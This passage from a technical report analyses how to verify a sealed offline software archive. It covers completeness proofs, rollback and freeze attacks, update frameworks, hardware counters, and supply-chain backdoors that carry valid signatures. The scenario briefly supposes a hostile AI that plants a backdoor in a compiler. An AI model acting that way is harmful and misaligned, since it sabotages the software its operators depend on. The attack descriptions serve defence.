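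Database researchers have studied completeness in more detail, because companies often let an outside firm answer queries on their data. *Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing* (Pang, Jain and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a staff table with salaries of 2,000, 3,500, 8,010, 12,100 and 25,000. A manager asks for everyone earning less than 10,000, and the firm returns the employees earning 2,000 and 8,010. Both records are authentic, but the answer is incomplete because it omits the employee earning 3,500.

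In *Authentic Data Publication over the Internet*, Devanbu, Gertz and colleagues define a complete answer as one containing every record that the data's owner would have returned to the same query. If the owner never entered an employee in the table, an answer without that employee is still complete. In the case of an archive, the sealer is like the owner, the opener is like the client, and whoever stores or carries the disc is like the outside firm. The definition therefore protects the opener against omissions by whoever stores or carries the disc, but not against omissions by the sealer.

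### Proofs of presence and absence

The methods these researchers use can prove that something is missing from a signed collection, which sounds like what the opener wants. Suppose the list of revoked keys in archive number 7 contains keys 10, 20, 30 and 40. The sealer makes a Merkle tree with these numbers as its leaves, in increasing order:

- a = H(10), b = H(20), c = H(30), d = H(40)
- x = H(a ‖ b) and y = H(c ‖ d)
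- root = H(x ‖ y)

A technician at another site has the signed root but not the list, and asks whether key 20 is revoked. The person with the disc sends back the hashes a and y. The technician uses these and H(20) to recompute the root, just as for a single file in an archive. The result matches the signed root, so key 20 is on the list.

For key 25, the person with the disc sends the entries on either side, 20 with the values a and y, and 30 with the values d and x. Both lead to the signed root. The order in which the technician joins the values shows that 20 is the last leaf of the left half and 30 is the first leaf of the right half. No leaf lies between them, so 25 is not on the list. Key 50 has a neighbour on only one side, and Pang and colleagues handle such cases by adding a dummy entry at each end.

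All of this assumes that the sealer sorted the leaves. *Eliminating counterevidence with applications to accountable certificate management* (Buldas, Laud and Lipmaa, 2002) gives the example of leaves in the order 10, 40, 20, 30. Keys 10 and 40 are neighbours, which appears to prove that 20 is absent, but 20 also has a valid path to the same root. A dishonest sealer could convince one technician that key 20 is revoked and another that it isn't.

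Anyone with the whole list can catch this by checking the order and recomputing the root, which is easy for an opener who has the disc. For people who don't have the list, Buldas and colleagues put a number in every node of the tree and compute each node's digest as H(left digest, number, right digest). Say 20 is at the top, with 10 on its left, 30 on its right, and 40 to the right of 30. To look for 25, the technician goes right at 20, because 25 is larger, and left at 30, because 25 is smaller. That place is empty, and node 30's digest covers that fact. Each comparison allows only one direction, so 25 could not be anywhere else. Buldas and colleagues prove that anyone who could produce contradictory answers under one root could also find a collision in the hash function.

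This improvement stops the sealer from giving two answers, but the sealer still chooses which answer to give. In *Authenticated dictionaries*, Naor and Nissim state the problem as proving membership or non-membership in a set that a trusted party has defined. If a thief stole key 25 in February and the sealer left it off the list, the proof that key 25 is absent is still correct. A technician who concludes that the key is safe to use is mistaken, and no tree can prevent that mistake. If somebody later discovers the theft, the proof may be useful as evidence against the sealer.

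### A specification from outside

The opener can't judge whether an archive is complete without a statement of what it should contain. For archive number 7, that might be everything needed to build and start the kernel on a blank computer, every security patch for these programs released before 1 March 2026, and every key revoked by then. The disc alone can't supply that statement reliably, because a sealer who leaves out the patches can also leave out the requirement to include them.

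Such a specification is hard to write. The software industry has tried to do it for a narrower question, what a given program is made of, with lists called software bills of materials. In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) point out that official definitions of a "component" differ. By their reading, system libraries count under the US executive order on software security but not under the definition from the NTIA, a US government agency. Code that a program loads while running counts under the definition from Germany's cybersecurity agency but not under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. They argue that without an agreed definition, nobody can say whether a list is complete.

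They propose counting any part from an external source that ships as executable code or runs with the product. They then tested five list-generating tools across six programming languages. The tools did well on parts that a package manager installs, but missed almost all parts that come from the build machine or are loaded at run time. Copied code is another gap. Reichmann and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 12.3 percent of the lines of code on GitHub in 2024 were copy-pasted. If a developer copies a flawed function from a library, the library's patch doesn't repair the copy, and a specification that requires "all patches to all listed components" won't help anyone find it.

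Tools can disagree widely even about ordinary packages. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) compared three generators' package lists for more than 3,000 projects with the projects' lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package that an installation uses. For JavaScript projects, Syft listed 43.78 percent of the packages on average and Trivy 32.71 percent, while cdxgen listed nearly all of them. For Rust projects, Syft listed 100 percent, cdxgen more than 99 percent and Trivy 83.85 percent. With the lockfiles removed, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists, which a sealer could still sign.

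Prado and colleagues found that most of the differences between Syft and Trivy were systematic and came from different assumptions, for example about which packages are in scope, so these figures don't mean that the tools are simply broken. Scope matters for an archive because people need a program's build tools to rebuild it but not to run it. Poor records in the projects themselves make the problem worse. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that 74.4 percent of the dependent packages detected had no explicit version. The opener can't tell from an entry without a version whether the program needs the repaired library or the flawed one.

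### Rebuilding everything offline

The best way to test an archive's completeness without an outside list is to rebuild its software from the archive alone. Someone takes a blank computer with no network connection, installs only what is on the disc, compiles every program from source and starts the compiled programs. The rebuild succeeds only if the archive contains everything each program needs to build and run.

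This test is very useful because missing parts usually cause an error. Package managers follow the chain of requirements from one package to the next and stop when they can't find something. When Prado and colleagues prepared their data, fresh installation failed for 55 of 2,105 JavaScript projects and 85 of 1,361 Rust projects, even with internet access. The main reasons were that publishers had withdrawn packages or that no set of versions met all the requirements. These were popular projects, and the failures came before anyone tried to compile them. An archive of source code that relies on the internet for the remaining parts will probably do worse after ten years in a safe.

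The computer has to be blank as well as offline. If the sealer tests the archive on their everyday workstation, a library already installed there can substitute for one missing from the disc without anyone noticing. The sealer should run the test before signing, when they can still fetch anything missing. An opener who discovers the omission after an attack may have nowhere safe to get the missing software.

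But suppose the sealer leaves out an item z that no other item needs. Then D(x) ⊆ A still holds for every remaining item x, and the rebuild succeeds. Security patches are like this, since an unpatched kernel compiles just as well as a patched one. So are the list of revoked keys and a note warning people not to use a certain version. Programs also compile without their test suites, although the opener then has fewer ways to check whether they work. One compiler is enough to build everything, but a particular check for a backdoor in that compiler requires a second one. A hostile sealer would want to leave out just these items, because they could alert the opener.

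A hostile sealer can also remove a program together with everything that depends on it. Even an empty archive meets the condition. Some omissions cause no error even when another program uses the missing part, because many build scripts check for optional libraries and, if one is missing, build the program without the feature that needs it. The rebuild succeeds, but the opener gets a program that lacks, say, encryption.

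The sealer could make the rebuild stricter with a script that stops unless the test suites pass and both compilers are present. This would catch accidental omissions, but a dishonest sealer would delete those checks before signing the script.

### A contents list published in advance

An organisation could avoid much of this trouble by publishing a list of contents before it seals the archive. Suppose it announces in a newspaper in January that archive number 7 will hold a compiler, a kernel, the kernel's security patches and a list of revoked keys. If the disc has no list of revoked keys, an opener who has the newspaper can tell that it is missing, even if the manifest matches the disc. The announcement also constrains a thief who steals the signing key in August and makes a new disc, because the opener will notice if anything on the published list is missing. This works as long as the opener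 gets the list by a route that the forger didn't control.

The list's usefulness depends on how it describes the files. If it gives only names, a "list of revoked keys" containing a single key satisfies it. If it gives digests, the files must already exist, so a list made in January records the patches as they were then and omits February's. A list of digests published on the day of sealing avoids that problem, but it only duplicates the manifest, including its omissions.

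A rule such as "every kernel patch released before 1 March 2026" works better than either, because it covers patches that nobody had written in January. To apply it, though, the opener needs a record from the kernel's developers of which patches they released. The Cyber Resilience Act may make related records easier to find, since it requires manufacturers to have software bills of materials from December 2027. Those will describe what is inside each product, which does not include a list of revoked keys.

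Whoever wrote the list must also have been honest, careful and free of the attacker's influence at the time. If the sealer wrote it, a patch that the sealer overlooked will be missing from both the list and the disc. It is better for a second person to write the list without seeing the sealer's selection, because an omission then goes unnoticed only if both people make the same mistake or work together. The opener also needs some assurance that other openers received the same list. Probably no one person can write the whole list. The kernel's developers know which patches they released and the certification authorities know which certificates they revoked, but only the organisation knows which programs it can't restart without.

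## Rollback: an old archive that still verifies

In a rollback attack, someone presents an older, validly signed archive in place of a newer one. Suppose the sealer makes one archive a year and made archive number 5 on 1 March 2024. That autumn, researchers find a flaw in its kernel that lets an intruder take over the computer through the network, and the sealer includes the patch in archives 6 and 7. In August 2026 a thief replaces archive number 7 in the safe with archive number 5, which they found on a shelf of old discs at another site. The signature still verifies, and if the opener installs the old kernel, the thief can use the flaw to take over the computer.

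The thief can print a 7 on the case, but the signed manifest still contains a 5. An opener who expects archive number 7 will notice the mismatch if they check the manifest, but one following an emergency plan from 2024 probably won't.

In the related freeze attack, the victim never learns that anything newer exists. For example, a branch office has archive number 5, and the thief intercepts every parcel and letter about the later ones. The office stays on number 5, whereas a rollback would give it an archive older than one it had already seen. The two attacks are the same for someone who has never seen any of the archives.

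### Why the disc alone can't reveal the swap

No design for the archive would let the opener detect the swap from the disc alone. The argument doesn't depend on the signature scheme:

1. On 2 March 2024, archive number 5 is the newest. An honest opener who takes it out that day has exactly what the sealer intended, so any useful check must pass.
2. In August 2026 another opener receives the same disc. This person remembers no other archive, has no clock and can't contact anyone. The input to their check is the same string of bits as in 2024.
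3. The same procedure with the same input gives the same result. The check passed in 2024, so it passes in 2026.

A randomized check passes with the same probability on both days, so a check that rejects more stale archives also rejects more fresh ones. A warning in archive number 7 doesn't help, because the opener never sees that disc. The sealer couldn't have put the warning in archive number 5 either, since nobody knew about the flaw in March 2024.

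The argument fails if any of its assumptions is false. For example, an opener who remembers seeing archive number 6 can reject anything with a lower number. But memory only sets a minimum, so someone who last saw archive number 4 will accept archive number 5 as an upgrade, even though number 6 exists.

An opener with a clock can check an expiry date. If the manifest of archive number 5 gives 1 April 2025 as the archive's last valid day, the opener can reject the archive in 2026. But the sealer had to choose that date without knowing when the next archive would be ready, and the opener's clock has to be right.

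If the opener has outside contact, it can ask the sealer which archive is newest or consult a public record. A thief who controls the connection could replay an answer the sealer gave in 2024. To prevent this, the opener includes a new random number in the question, and the sealer signs that number together with the answer.

The argument also covers only the bits, not the physical disc. The thief's copy may look too new or lack a numbered seal. But the opener has to know which seal to expect, and that again requires memory or outside contact.

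Finally, the opener could drop the requirement that the check pass when the archive is new, and refuse every archive. Nobody could then trick them with an old one, but they couldn't rebuild their computers.

### The attack on package managers

Cappos and colleagues described both attacks in their study of ten package managers and called rollback a "replay attack". They assumed an attacker who can answer a computer's requests for software and has old signed packages, some with flaws the attacker knows how to exploit. The attacker has no signing key and knows of no flaw in any current version.

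All ten package managers were vulnerable to freeze attacks. Stork, the researchers' own package manager, prevented replay by checking that the timestamps on its signed files kept increasing. Three others, including Debian's APT, had a timestamp in their signed top-level file but never compared it with the previous one. *Attacks on Package Managers*, a summary by the same researchers, uses OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, as an example. After a repaired version comes out, the signature on the old list of files still verifies, so a malicious mirror can keep serving that list and the insecure version.

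To estimate the damage, the researchers ran an honest CentOS mirror for 13 days and recorded which packages people downloaded. They then picked 25 outdated package versions at random, assumed that an attacker could exploit them, and calculated how many computers a malicious mirror would have compromised. An attacker who could mix old versions freely would have compromised around 900. The figure fell below 500 if the package manager required all files to come from the same moment, and to zero if it also protected against replay and freeze attacks.

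These figures are rough. Most package managers won't replace an installed package with an older one, so replay works only on new installations. The mirror's records didn't distinguish installations from updates, so the estimates for replay are upper limits. On the other hand, a real attacker would look for flaws in popular packages instead of picking at random. Blocking downgrades doesn't protect someone who opens an archive on a blank computer, because every installation there is new.

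In *package managers still vulnerable* (2009), Samuel and Cappos reported that most major package managers and distributions had begun to fix the problems, but that some of the most popular still didn't fully protect their users. A reply on a Debian mailing list, *Re: A Look In the Mirror* (2010), objected that a "proactive" user could already cope by running debsecan, which lists known flaws in the installed packages, and consulting Debian's public security tracker. That is reasonable advice for someone with an internet connection, but a person opening an offline archive may not have one.

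*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) separates three things an updater must authenticate: the content of the updates, their timeliness, and whether the files belong together. Of the 16 update systems and variants it examined, four had no protection for timeliness. The others relied on a live exchange with a server, usually over a secure connection, though two made the secure connection optional. None used signed files to show that its information was recent. An archive in a safe consists only of stored files, so it cannot provide a live exchange.

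### The Update Framework

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework so that clients can use signed files to check that updates are current, and so that a stolen key does less damage. It splits signing among four roles with separate keys. The 2010 paper calls the snapshot role "release", and the expiry times in the table follow its recommendations.

| Role | What it signs | Attack it stops | Suggested expiry |
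|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys for all four roles | Continued use of a stolen key after its replacement | Up to several years |
| Targets | Digests and sizes of the software files | Altered or invented software | About the time until the next release |
| Snapshot | Version numbers of all the targets files | Mixing files from different times | Slightly longer than the time between changes |
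| Timestamp | Digest and version number of the latest snapshot file | Freeze | A day or two, if mirrors copy the files daily |

The Update Framework uses version numbers to stop rollback. The updater must save the latest copy of each role's file and reject any copy it receives afterward with a lower version number. If the updater last saved version 700 of the timestamp file and a malicious mirror offers version 500, the updater discards it and reports a possible rollback attack.

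The mirror could instead keep offering file 700 after file 701 has come out. The version number hasn't gone down, so the updater accepts the file at first. But file 700 expires within a day or two, and the updater must not trust it after that. The mirror can still block the update, but it can't make the computer appear up to date for long.

The timestamp key has to sign constantly, so it is usually kept on a networked machine, where theft is more likely. A thief who gets it can sign new timestamps for an old snapshot and prolong a freeze, but only until one of the other roles' files expires. To install malicious software, the thief would also need the snapshot and targets keys, or enough of the root keys.

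### Why this suits a sealed archive badly

A timestamp file that lasts two days expires while the archive is still in the safe. If the opener enforces the expiry date, they reject the genuine archive number 7 along with the planted archive number 5. If they ignore the date, they lose protection against freezing. The sealer could choose an expiry date ten years ahead, but then both archives would still be valid in 2026.

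A one-year limit works if somebody replaces the disc every year. If the sealer's organisation collapses in an emergency, the last archive it made will expire with nothing to replace it. IETF's *RFC 9124*, a 2022 document on updates for small connected devices, addresses a similar case by recommending that the last firmware a manufacturer issues for a device should have no expiry date. A manufacturer can plan the end of a product, but a sealer may not know which archive will be the last.

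Expiry dates also depend on the clock, and Samuel and colleagues note that an attacker who changes a computer's clock can hide that a file has expired. After an attack, the opener shouldn't trust the clock on an ordinary computer, but they probably know what year it is. For this reason, the IETF suggests showing the user the expiry date for confirmation. A date from March 2024 should worry an opener who knows that the sealer makes an archive every year.

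The last-seen version number causes more trouble, because The Update Framework keeps it on the computer that installs the updates. That computer may now be lost, or the attacker may control it. The attacker could lower the stored number to let archive number 5 through, or raise it to 900 so that the genuine archive number 7 looks like a rollback. Raising version numbers this way is a fast-forward attack. The framework can recover from one if the root role issues new timestamp and snapshot keys and the new root file reaches the updaters, which then delete their saved files for both roles.

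A replacement computer has no last-seen sequence number, so any archive counts as newer than what it has. The IETF describes a similar threat to a device that has been offline for a long time. An attacker sends the device firmware that is older than the latest version but newer than what is installed, so it passes the sequence number check.

A notebook can replace the computer's memory. Each time the sealer makes an archive, someone writes its number, date and manifest digest in a notebook kept in another building. The opener can then compare the disc with the last entry. The thief has to tamper with the notebook as well to get archive number 5 accepted. The method is cheap and works even if every computer is compromised, but somebody has to remember to make the entry, and the opener has to know that the notebook exists.

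Rollback also affects revocation, because the list of revoked keys in archive number 5 stops at March 2024. Revocation can fail even without a rollback, as it did for the software company Red Hat in 2008. According to Samuel and colleagues, an intruder got Red Hat's system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe but had no secure way to make computers stop trusting the key or the malicious packages.

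The Update Framework handles key changes with a chain of root files. Enough of the previous file's keys and enough of the new file's keys must sign each new root file, so an updater with an old one can verify the later versions in order. This can work offline if the sealer puts every root file on the disc. But the chain in archive number 5 ends in March 2024, and the thief can withhold the later root files without any key by keeping the later discs from the opener.

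### Counters in hardware

The opener would be better protected if the computer kept its record of accepted versions where an attacker couldn't change it. Many devices have a counter that ordinary software can raise but not lower. Android's Verified Boot, which checks a phone's operating system before starting it, uses such counters. Each system image contains one or more numbers called rollback indexes, and the phone stores the highest value it has accepted for each. A locked phone starts an image only if each of the image's indexes is at least as high as the stored value.

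Suppose the phone has stored the numbers 42 and 101. It holds an old system with indexes 42 and 101 and an update with 43 and 103, so it can start either one. Once the update has run successfully, the phone raises its stored numbers to 43 and 103 and then refuses the old system, because 42 is less than 43. It doesn't raise the numbers sooner because it would need the old system if the update failed.

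The stored numbers must be kept where the operating system can't reach them, because an attacker may have taken it over. U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes one arrangement that keeps them in RPMB, a special partition of the device's storage.

The counter helps only if the developers raise an image's index when they fix security flaws, as they are supposed to. If they don't set the index, it is 0 and the counter never rises. The counter also records only what that device has run, so if archive number 7 has been in the safe since March, it hasn't raised any device's counter.

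Someone with the phone in hand can reset the counters by unlocking the device. Android requires the phone to confirm that a person is physically present, erase the user's data and set every counter to zero. A remote attacker can't do this unnoticed, but an owner who needs the old system can still start it.

PCs have had more trouble with old recovery discs. Secure Boot is a feature of a PC's firmware, the built-in software that runs first. It checks the signature on the boot manager, the program that starts Windows. Malware called BlackLotus got around this check, and closing the gap meant revoking boot managers that Microsoft had signed itself. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) sets out four steps:

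1. Add a certificate from 2023 to the firmware's list of trusted certificates.
2. Install a boot manager signed under that certificate.
3. Put the old certificate, from 2011, on the firmware's forbidden list. This blocks every Windows boot manager signed under it, because Microsoft found that more reliable than listing the vulnerable ones individually.
4. Store a minimum version number in the firmware. The new boot manager compares its own number with this one when it starts and refuses to run if its number is lower.

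The last two steps prevent rollback, but they can also block recovery. Microsoft warns that a PC with the revocation won't start from existing recovery discs that have the old boot manager. Reformatting the disk doesn't undo the change, and people have to update their recovery discs again whenever the minimum version number rises. Veritas' *Unable to boot using BMR boot media after enabled the revocation* (2025) reports the same startup problem with one company's backup product. According to a support notice from the backup company Veeam, reproduced by BugZero, Windows also won't start after someone restores a PC to a backup from before the change. The revocation was still optional in June 2026, and Microsoft had promised at least six months' notice before making it compulsory.

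Suppose archive number 7 includes a Windows recovery disc from March 2026, and a routine update in July raises the minimum version number on the organisation's PCs. When the organisation discovers the attack in August, the disc won't start on any of those PCs, because the firmware applies the same rule to an owner's recovery disc as to an attacker's old boot manager. An intruder with administrator rights could also cause this on purpose by carrying out Microsoft's steps, which take a few commands.

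Microsoft's recovery procedure is to turn off Secure Boot, reset its keys to the factory settings, start the PC from the disc and then turn Secure Boot on again. While Secure Boot is off, the PC has no protection against malware like BlackLotus. The sealer can prepare by printing the procedure and testing the disc on a PC with all the current revocations. A safer option is to store an unused computer with the archive. It receives no updates, so its minimum version number can't rise above the archive's.

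### When the older archive is the better one

All these defences assume that newer software is safer, which may be false after a recent compromise. Suppose the hostile AI planted a backdoor in the compiler in November 2025. Archive number 7 contains the backdoor, while archive number 5 contains only the kernel flaw, which everyone now knows about. An attacker can use that flaw only through the network, so it does little harm on a computer that stays offline during the rebuilding. The opener might then deliberately install archive number 5, the same disc that the thief would have planted.

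If the opener knew when the compromise began, they could use the newest archive from before then (here number 6, from March 2025). Usually they have only an estimate, and an attacker can try to influence it. If the attacker plants evidence that the compromise began in 2024, the opener may reject archives 6 and 7 and use number 5, which contains the flaw.

The sealer therefore has a reason to keep the old archives, although destroying them would make rollback harder. The archives should be locked away, and a dated list of their known flaws should be stored separately. Hardware counters need to let the owner start an older system, as Android's do. An opener who goes back to archive number 5 will still want the kernel patch from archive number 6 before connecting the computer to a network. If they no longer trust archive number 6, someone will have to read the patch line by line before applying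 it.

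## Compromise before sealing: a valid signature on a backdoor

Suppose again that the compiler on archive number 7 has had a backdoor since November 2025, and the sealer copied it in February without knowing. In August every check succeeds, because nobody has changed the file since the signing. The opener installs a backdoored compiler even though everyone has followed the procedure. This is a pre-sealing compromise, meaning the harmful content was already in the software when the sealer signed it.

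### Why a backdoor doesn't affect the check

The argument has four steps:

1. Whether a signature verifies depends only on the public key, the signature and the signed bits.
2. Signing is a calculation on those bits. It doesn't run the program or examine what the program would do.
3. A signature scheme has to work for every message. For any key pair and any message m, Verify(pk, m, Sign(sk, m)) = 1. One such message is the manifest of an archive with a backdoored compiler.
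4. So if the sealer would have signed the archive with or without the backdoor, the check succeeds either way, and its result gives the opener no information about which archive they have.

A longer key or a better signature scheme makes no difference, because these only make signatures harder to forge, and the signature here is genuine. Cox (2025), in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, calls software authentication the nearest thing to a true success story in the field, but it can't help here because the backdoor was added before the archive was signed.

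Step 4 assumes that the sealer would have signed either way. If the sealer inspects the software and might refuse to sign a bad compiler, the signature does carry some information.

### A 1 percent chance before and after

Suppose there are 10,000 archives like number 7, from sealers who sign without inspecting anything. If 1 percent had a backdoor before sealing and, independently, someone altered 5 percent in storage, then 100 archives have an early backdoor and 500 have been altered, with 5 in both groups.

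All 500 altered archives fail the signature check. The other 9,500 pass, and 95 of those, still 1 percent, contain a backdoor added before signing.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule. Write B for "the archive had a backdoor before sealing" and V for "the signature verifies". Then

P(B | V) = P(V | B) · P(B) / [P(V | B) · P(B) + P(V | not B) · P(not B)]

Here P(V | B) and P(V | not B) are both 0.95, so they cancel and leave P(B | V) = P(B) = 0.01. They would cancel for any starting probability, so an opener who thought there was a 20 percent chance of an early backdoor should still think so after a successful check.

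Suppose an archive altered in storage has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the signature check, to allow for some unknown weakness in the cryptography. A successful check then lowers the probability that someone altered the archive in storage from 5 percent to about 1 in 19 million. The chance that anything is wrong falls from about 6 percent to 1 percent, so the check is well worth doing, but practically all of the remaining risk is that the archive was compromised before it was sealed.

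The figure of exactly 1 percent assumes that early backdoors and later tampering are independent. But an attacker whose backdoor is already on the disc has no reason to break into the safe. If none of the 100 backdoored archives were among the 500 altered ones, all 100 would be among the 9,500 that pass, making up 1.05 percent of them. An archive with a valid signature would then be very slightly more likely to contain a backdoor than one picked at random from the full set.

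### From the author to the signer

Before software reaches the sealer, developers write it, combine it with other people's code and compile it with tools that usually run on a build server. A signing service may then sign the result. Attackers have compromised every one of these stages, and their victims received software with genuine signatures or other valid credentials.

The 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression program that many versions of Linux include, came from one of the program's maintainers. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful patches. Accounts that were probably fake pressed the overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly.

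In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that allowed an attacker to run commands on certain Linux computers without logging in. Most of the backdoor was hidden in test files, which reviewers had little reason to study. The part that activated it was only in the release file, not in the project's public source code. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the release files. The signature correctly identified an official maintainer, who was also the attacker.

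Signatures and digests did make the attack harder. Cox notes that Debian's checks prevented Jia Tan from altering an existing copy of xz, so the attack needed a new version. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that a remote-login program used more processor time than usual. If the sealer had filled archive number 5 from Debian's unstable edition on 1 March 2024, the disc would have contained the backdoor four weeks before Freund's public warning.

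An attacker can also change an honest author's source code. In September 2026 someone used a maintainer's account to add malicious code to dforge-mcp, a package on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software. The code, a loader called GHAPPIER, gave the attacker remote control of any computer that ran it. The project's automated build service compiled and published the package as usual. The release carried a valid and accurate provenance attestation, a signed statement of where, from what source and by what process a file was built. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the security company CloudSEK, reports that the attestation names the attacker's change to the source code.

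The malicious version was the latest one for less than 36 minutes, and CloudSEK found no evidence that it had compromised any organisation. Online, a maintainer can withdraw a bad release and publish a good one, but a sealer who downloaded the package during those 36 minutes would have stored the bad version for years. Any attempt to repair it would look like tampering when checked against the manifest.

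Most programs also depend on packages written by people neither the author nor the sealer has met. Kubelet, a small part of a popular system for running programs on many servers, needs 1,581 packages, according to Cox. If each had a one-in-100,000 chance of containing a backdoor when the sealer copied it, the chance of at least one backdoor would be about 1.6 percent.

Programs use the dependency keyv to store data temporarily, and it had about 127 million downloads a week. On 4 August 2026 attackers took over its maintainer's account, added malicious code to the source and released version 6.0.0 through the project's normal build service. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that this release had a valid, signed attestation too. The package still worked normally after installation, so a quick test would have found nothing wrong.

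The malware belonged to the Shai-Hulud family, which steals login credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of other packages. Two days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) put the total at more than 1,300 package versions. Together these packages had 2 billion downloads a month, which measures their popularity, not the number of infected computers. The attestation for keyv correctly showed that the project's build service had made version 6.0.0 from the project's source code. A sealer who had never heard of keyv could still have archived it as part of another program, under the genuine signature of that program's developers.

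An attacker can infect programs whose source code is clean by tampering with the tools that build them. In 2015 researchers found a modified copy of Xcode, Apple's software for making iPhone apps, on file-sharing sites in China, which developers used because downloads were faster there. Cox recounts that the copy, called XcodeGhost, added malicious code to every app it built, including at least two widely used ones. The developers' signatures correctly showed who had released the apps, but the developers didn't know the apps contained malicious code. A subverted compiler in an archive would infect the programs it built in the same way.

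Intruders took control of the build server at SolarWinds, which makes network management software called Orion. They installed a program that waited until Orion was about to be compiled and then swapped in altered source files (Krebs on Security, 2021). The resulting Orion update contained a backdoor called Sunburst. The company's stored source code remained clean, so a reviewer who read all of it would have missed the attack. Cox cites a US Air Force security review from 1974 that had already suggested hiding a change in a compiled program and leaving its source code alone.

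SolarWinds signed several of the backdoored updates between March and May 2020, according to Google Cloud, and the signatures correctly identified the company. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded affected versions, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. The backdoor, Sunburst, could do nothing on a server without internet access because it couldn't contact its operators. Computers rebuilt offline would have the same protection until someone connected them to the internet. On an offline computer, a backdoored compiler is more dangerous than Sunburst because it needs no connection to infect the programs it compiles.

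An attacker can also get a legitimate signer to sign a malicious file. In May 2026, attackers ran their own code inside the automated release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. They used that process's credentials to publish 84 infected versions of 42 packages, with valid attestations that correctly identified TanStack's release process. *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, according to TanStack, nobody had stolen its npm publishing tokens or compromised the publishing workflow itself. The attackers had prepared the malicious code in a separate copy of the project, so someone who read TanStack's official source code might not have found it.

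### What provenance attestations add

An ordinary signature links a file to a key. A provenance attestation also links the file to a particular version of the source code and build process. On npm, the build service supplies this information, Sigstore's servers sign it, and a public log keeps a copy.

This stops some attacks. A thief who has only a maintainer's publishing password can upload a bad package from a laptop, but can't get an attestation from the project's build service. An opener who requires one will therefore reject the package. Attestations can also expose a build from the wrong source code. SLSA, an industry framework for securing the route from source code to user, gives the example of Webmin, a server management tool. An attacker changed Webmin's build system to use files that didn't match the project's official source. A build server that met SLSA's requirements would have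 recorded which files it used.

Attestations also help investigators find where malware came in during a cleanup. The log entry for the GHAPPIER release, for example, still points to the change that introduced it.

None of this shows that the source code is safe. After the GHAPPIER attack, CloudSEK wrote, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." npm's *Generating provenance statements* gives the same warning and describes the attestation as a link to source code that developers can then audit. In the GHAPPIER case, anyone with permission to change the source, including the attacker, could in effect publish a release.

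A project can also legally change owners. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* describes an author who sells a popular browser extension to a new owner, who then makes it mine bitcoin at the users' expense. The new owner is entitled to release new versions, so every attestation would be accurate. SLSA treats trust in the producer separately from integrity.

In the example of 10,000 archives, suppose that 40 of the 100 early backdoors came from uploads that bypassed the project's build service, and 60 came through its own source code or build process. Someone who requires attestations before opening an archive rejects the 40. That leaves 60 backdoors in 9,960 archives, or about 0.6 percent instead of 1 percent.

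That split is invented, and the real one is probably getting worse for defenders. In May 2026 a researcher at the security company StepSecurity called the TanStack malware the first documented npm worm to produce validly attested packages. The keyv attack followed in August. Later that month, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious releases, all with valid provenance, and GHAPPIER came in September. Brad LaPorte, marketing chief of Morphisec, argued in SC Media after the keyv attack that people had begun to treat a check on a package's custody as a check on whether it was malicious. Morphisec sells security products, but his point still holds.

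An attestation can also be false. If the SolarWinds intruders had controlled the system that wrote the attestations, they could have made it attest that the software was built from the clean source code. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results, so an attacker would have to compromise all three.

A sealer who wants attestations to be useful offline should store them on the disc with the exact source code they refer to, because an opener without an internet connection can't follow a link to it. Somebody still has to read the source code.

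### If the sealer reviewed the software

If a sealer examines the software first and wouldn't have signed a backdoored compiler, the condition in step 4 doesn't hold. The signature is then evidence against a backdoor, to the extent that the review would have caught one.

We can reuse the example of 10,000 archives, ignoring tampering in storage and assuming that each sealer reviews the contents and refuses to sign if they find a backdoor. If sealers find 50 percent of backdoors, they reject 50 of the 100 bad archives and sign the other 50 along with the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that a signed archive has a backdoor is then 50 in 9,950, or about 0.5 percent. If they find 90 percent, the chance is 10 in 9,910, or about 0.1 percent.

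In general, if p is the chance of a backdoor before the review and c is the share of backdoors that the review catches, the chance for a signed archive is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

The table also gives results for an opener who starts with a 20 percent suspicion, perhaps because a hostile AI is known to have had access to the software's suppliers.

| Chance before review | No review | Review catches 50% | Review catches 90% |
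|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 11.1% | 2.4% |

These figures assume that the sealer never rejects a clean archive by mistake. A few false alarms make little difference, but if the sealer rejected clean archives as often as backdoored ones, their signature would be no evidence that an archive was clean.

The reassurance comes from the review, and the signature ties the review to these exact bits. Without the signature, someone could replace the compiler after the review. But the signature looks the same whether or not a review took place, so the opener also has to estimate how likely a review was. If each sealer is as likely to sign without looking as to carry out the 90 percent review, sealers catch only 45 of the 100 backdoors on average, and the chance of a backdoor in a signed archive is about 0.55 percent.

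Many signers do no such review. Kalu, Singla and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners at 13 organisations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024). They found that some organisations sign to establish where software came from, some to back up other security measures, and others merely to meet a requirement. An opener who knows nothing about the sealer's habits shouldn't assume a review. A note in the manifest can record who reviewed which files and how, but it doesn't prove that the review took place.

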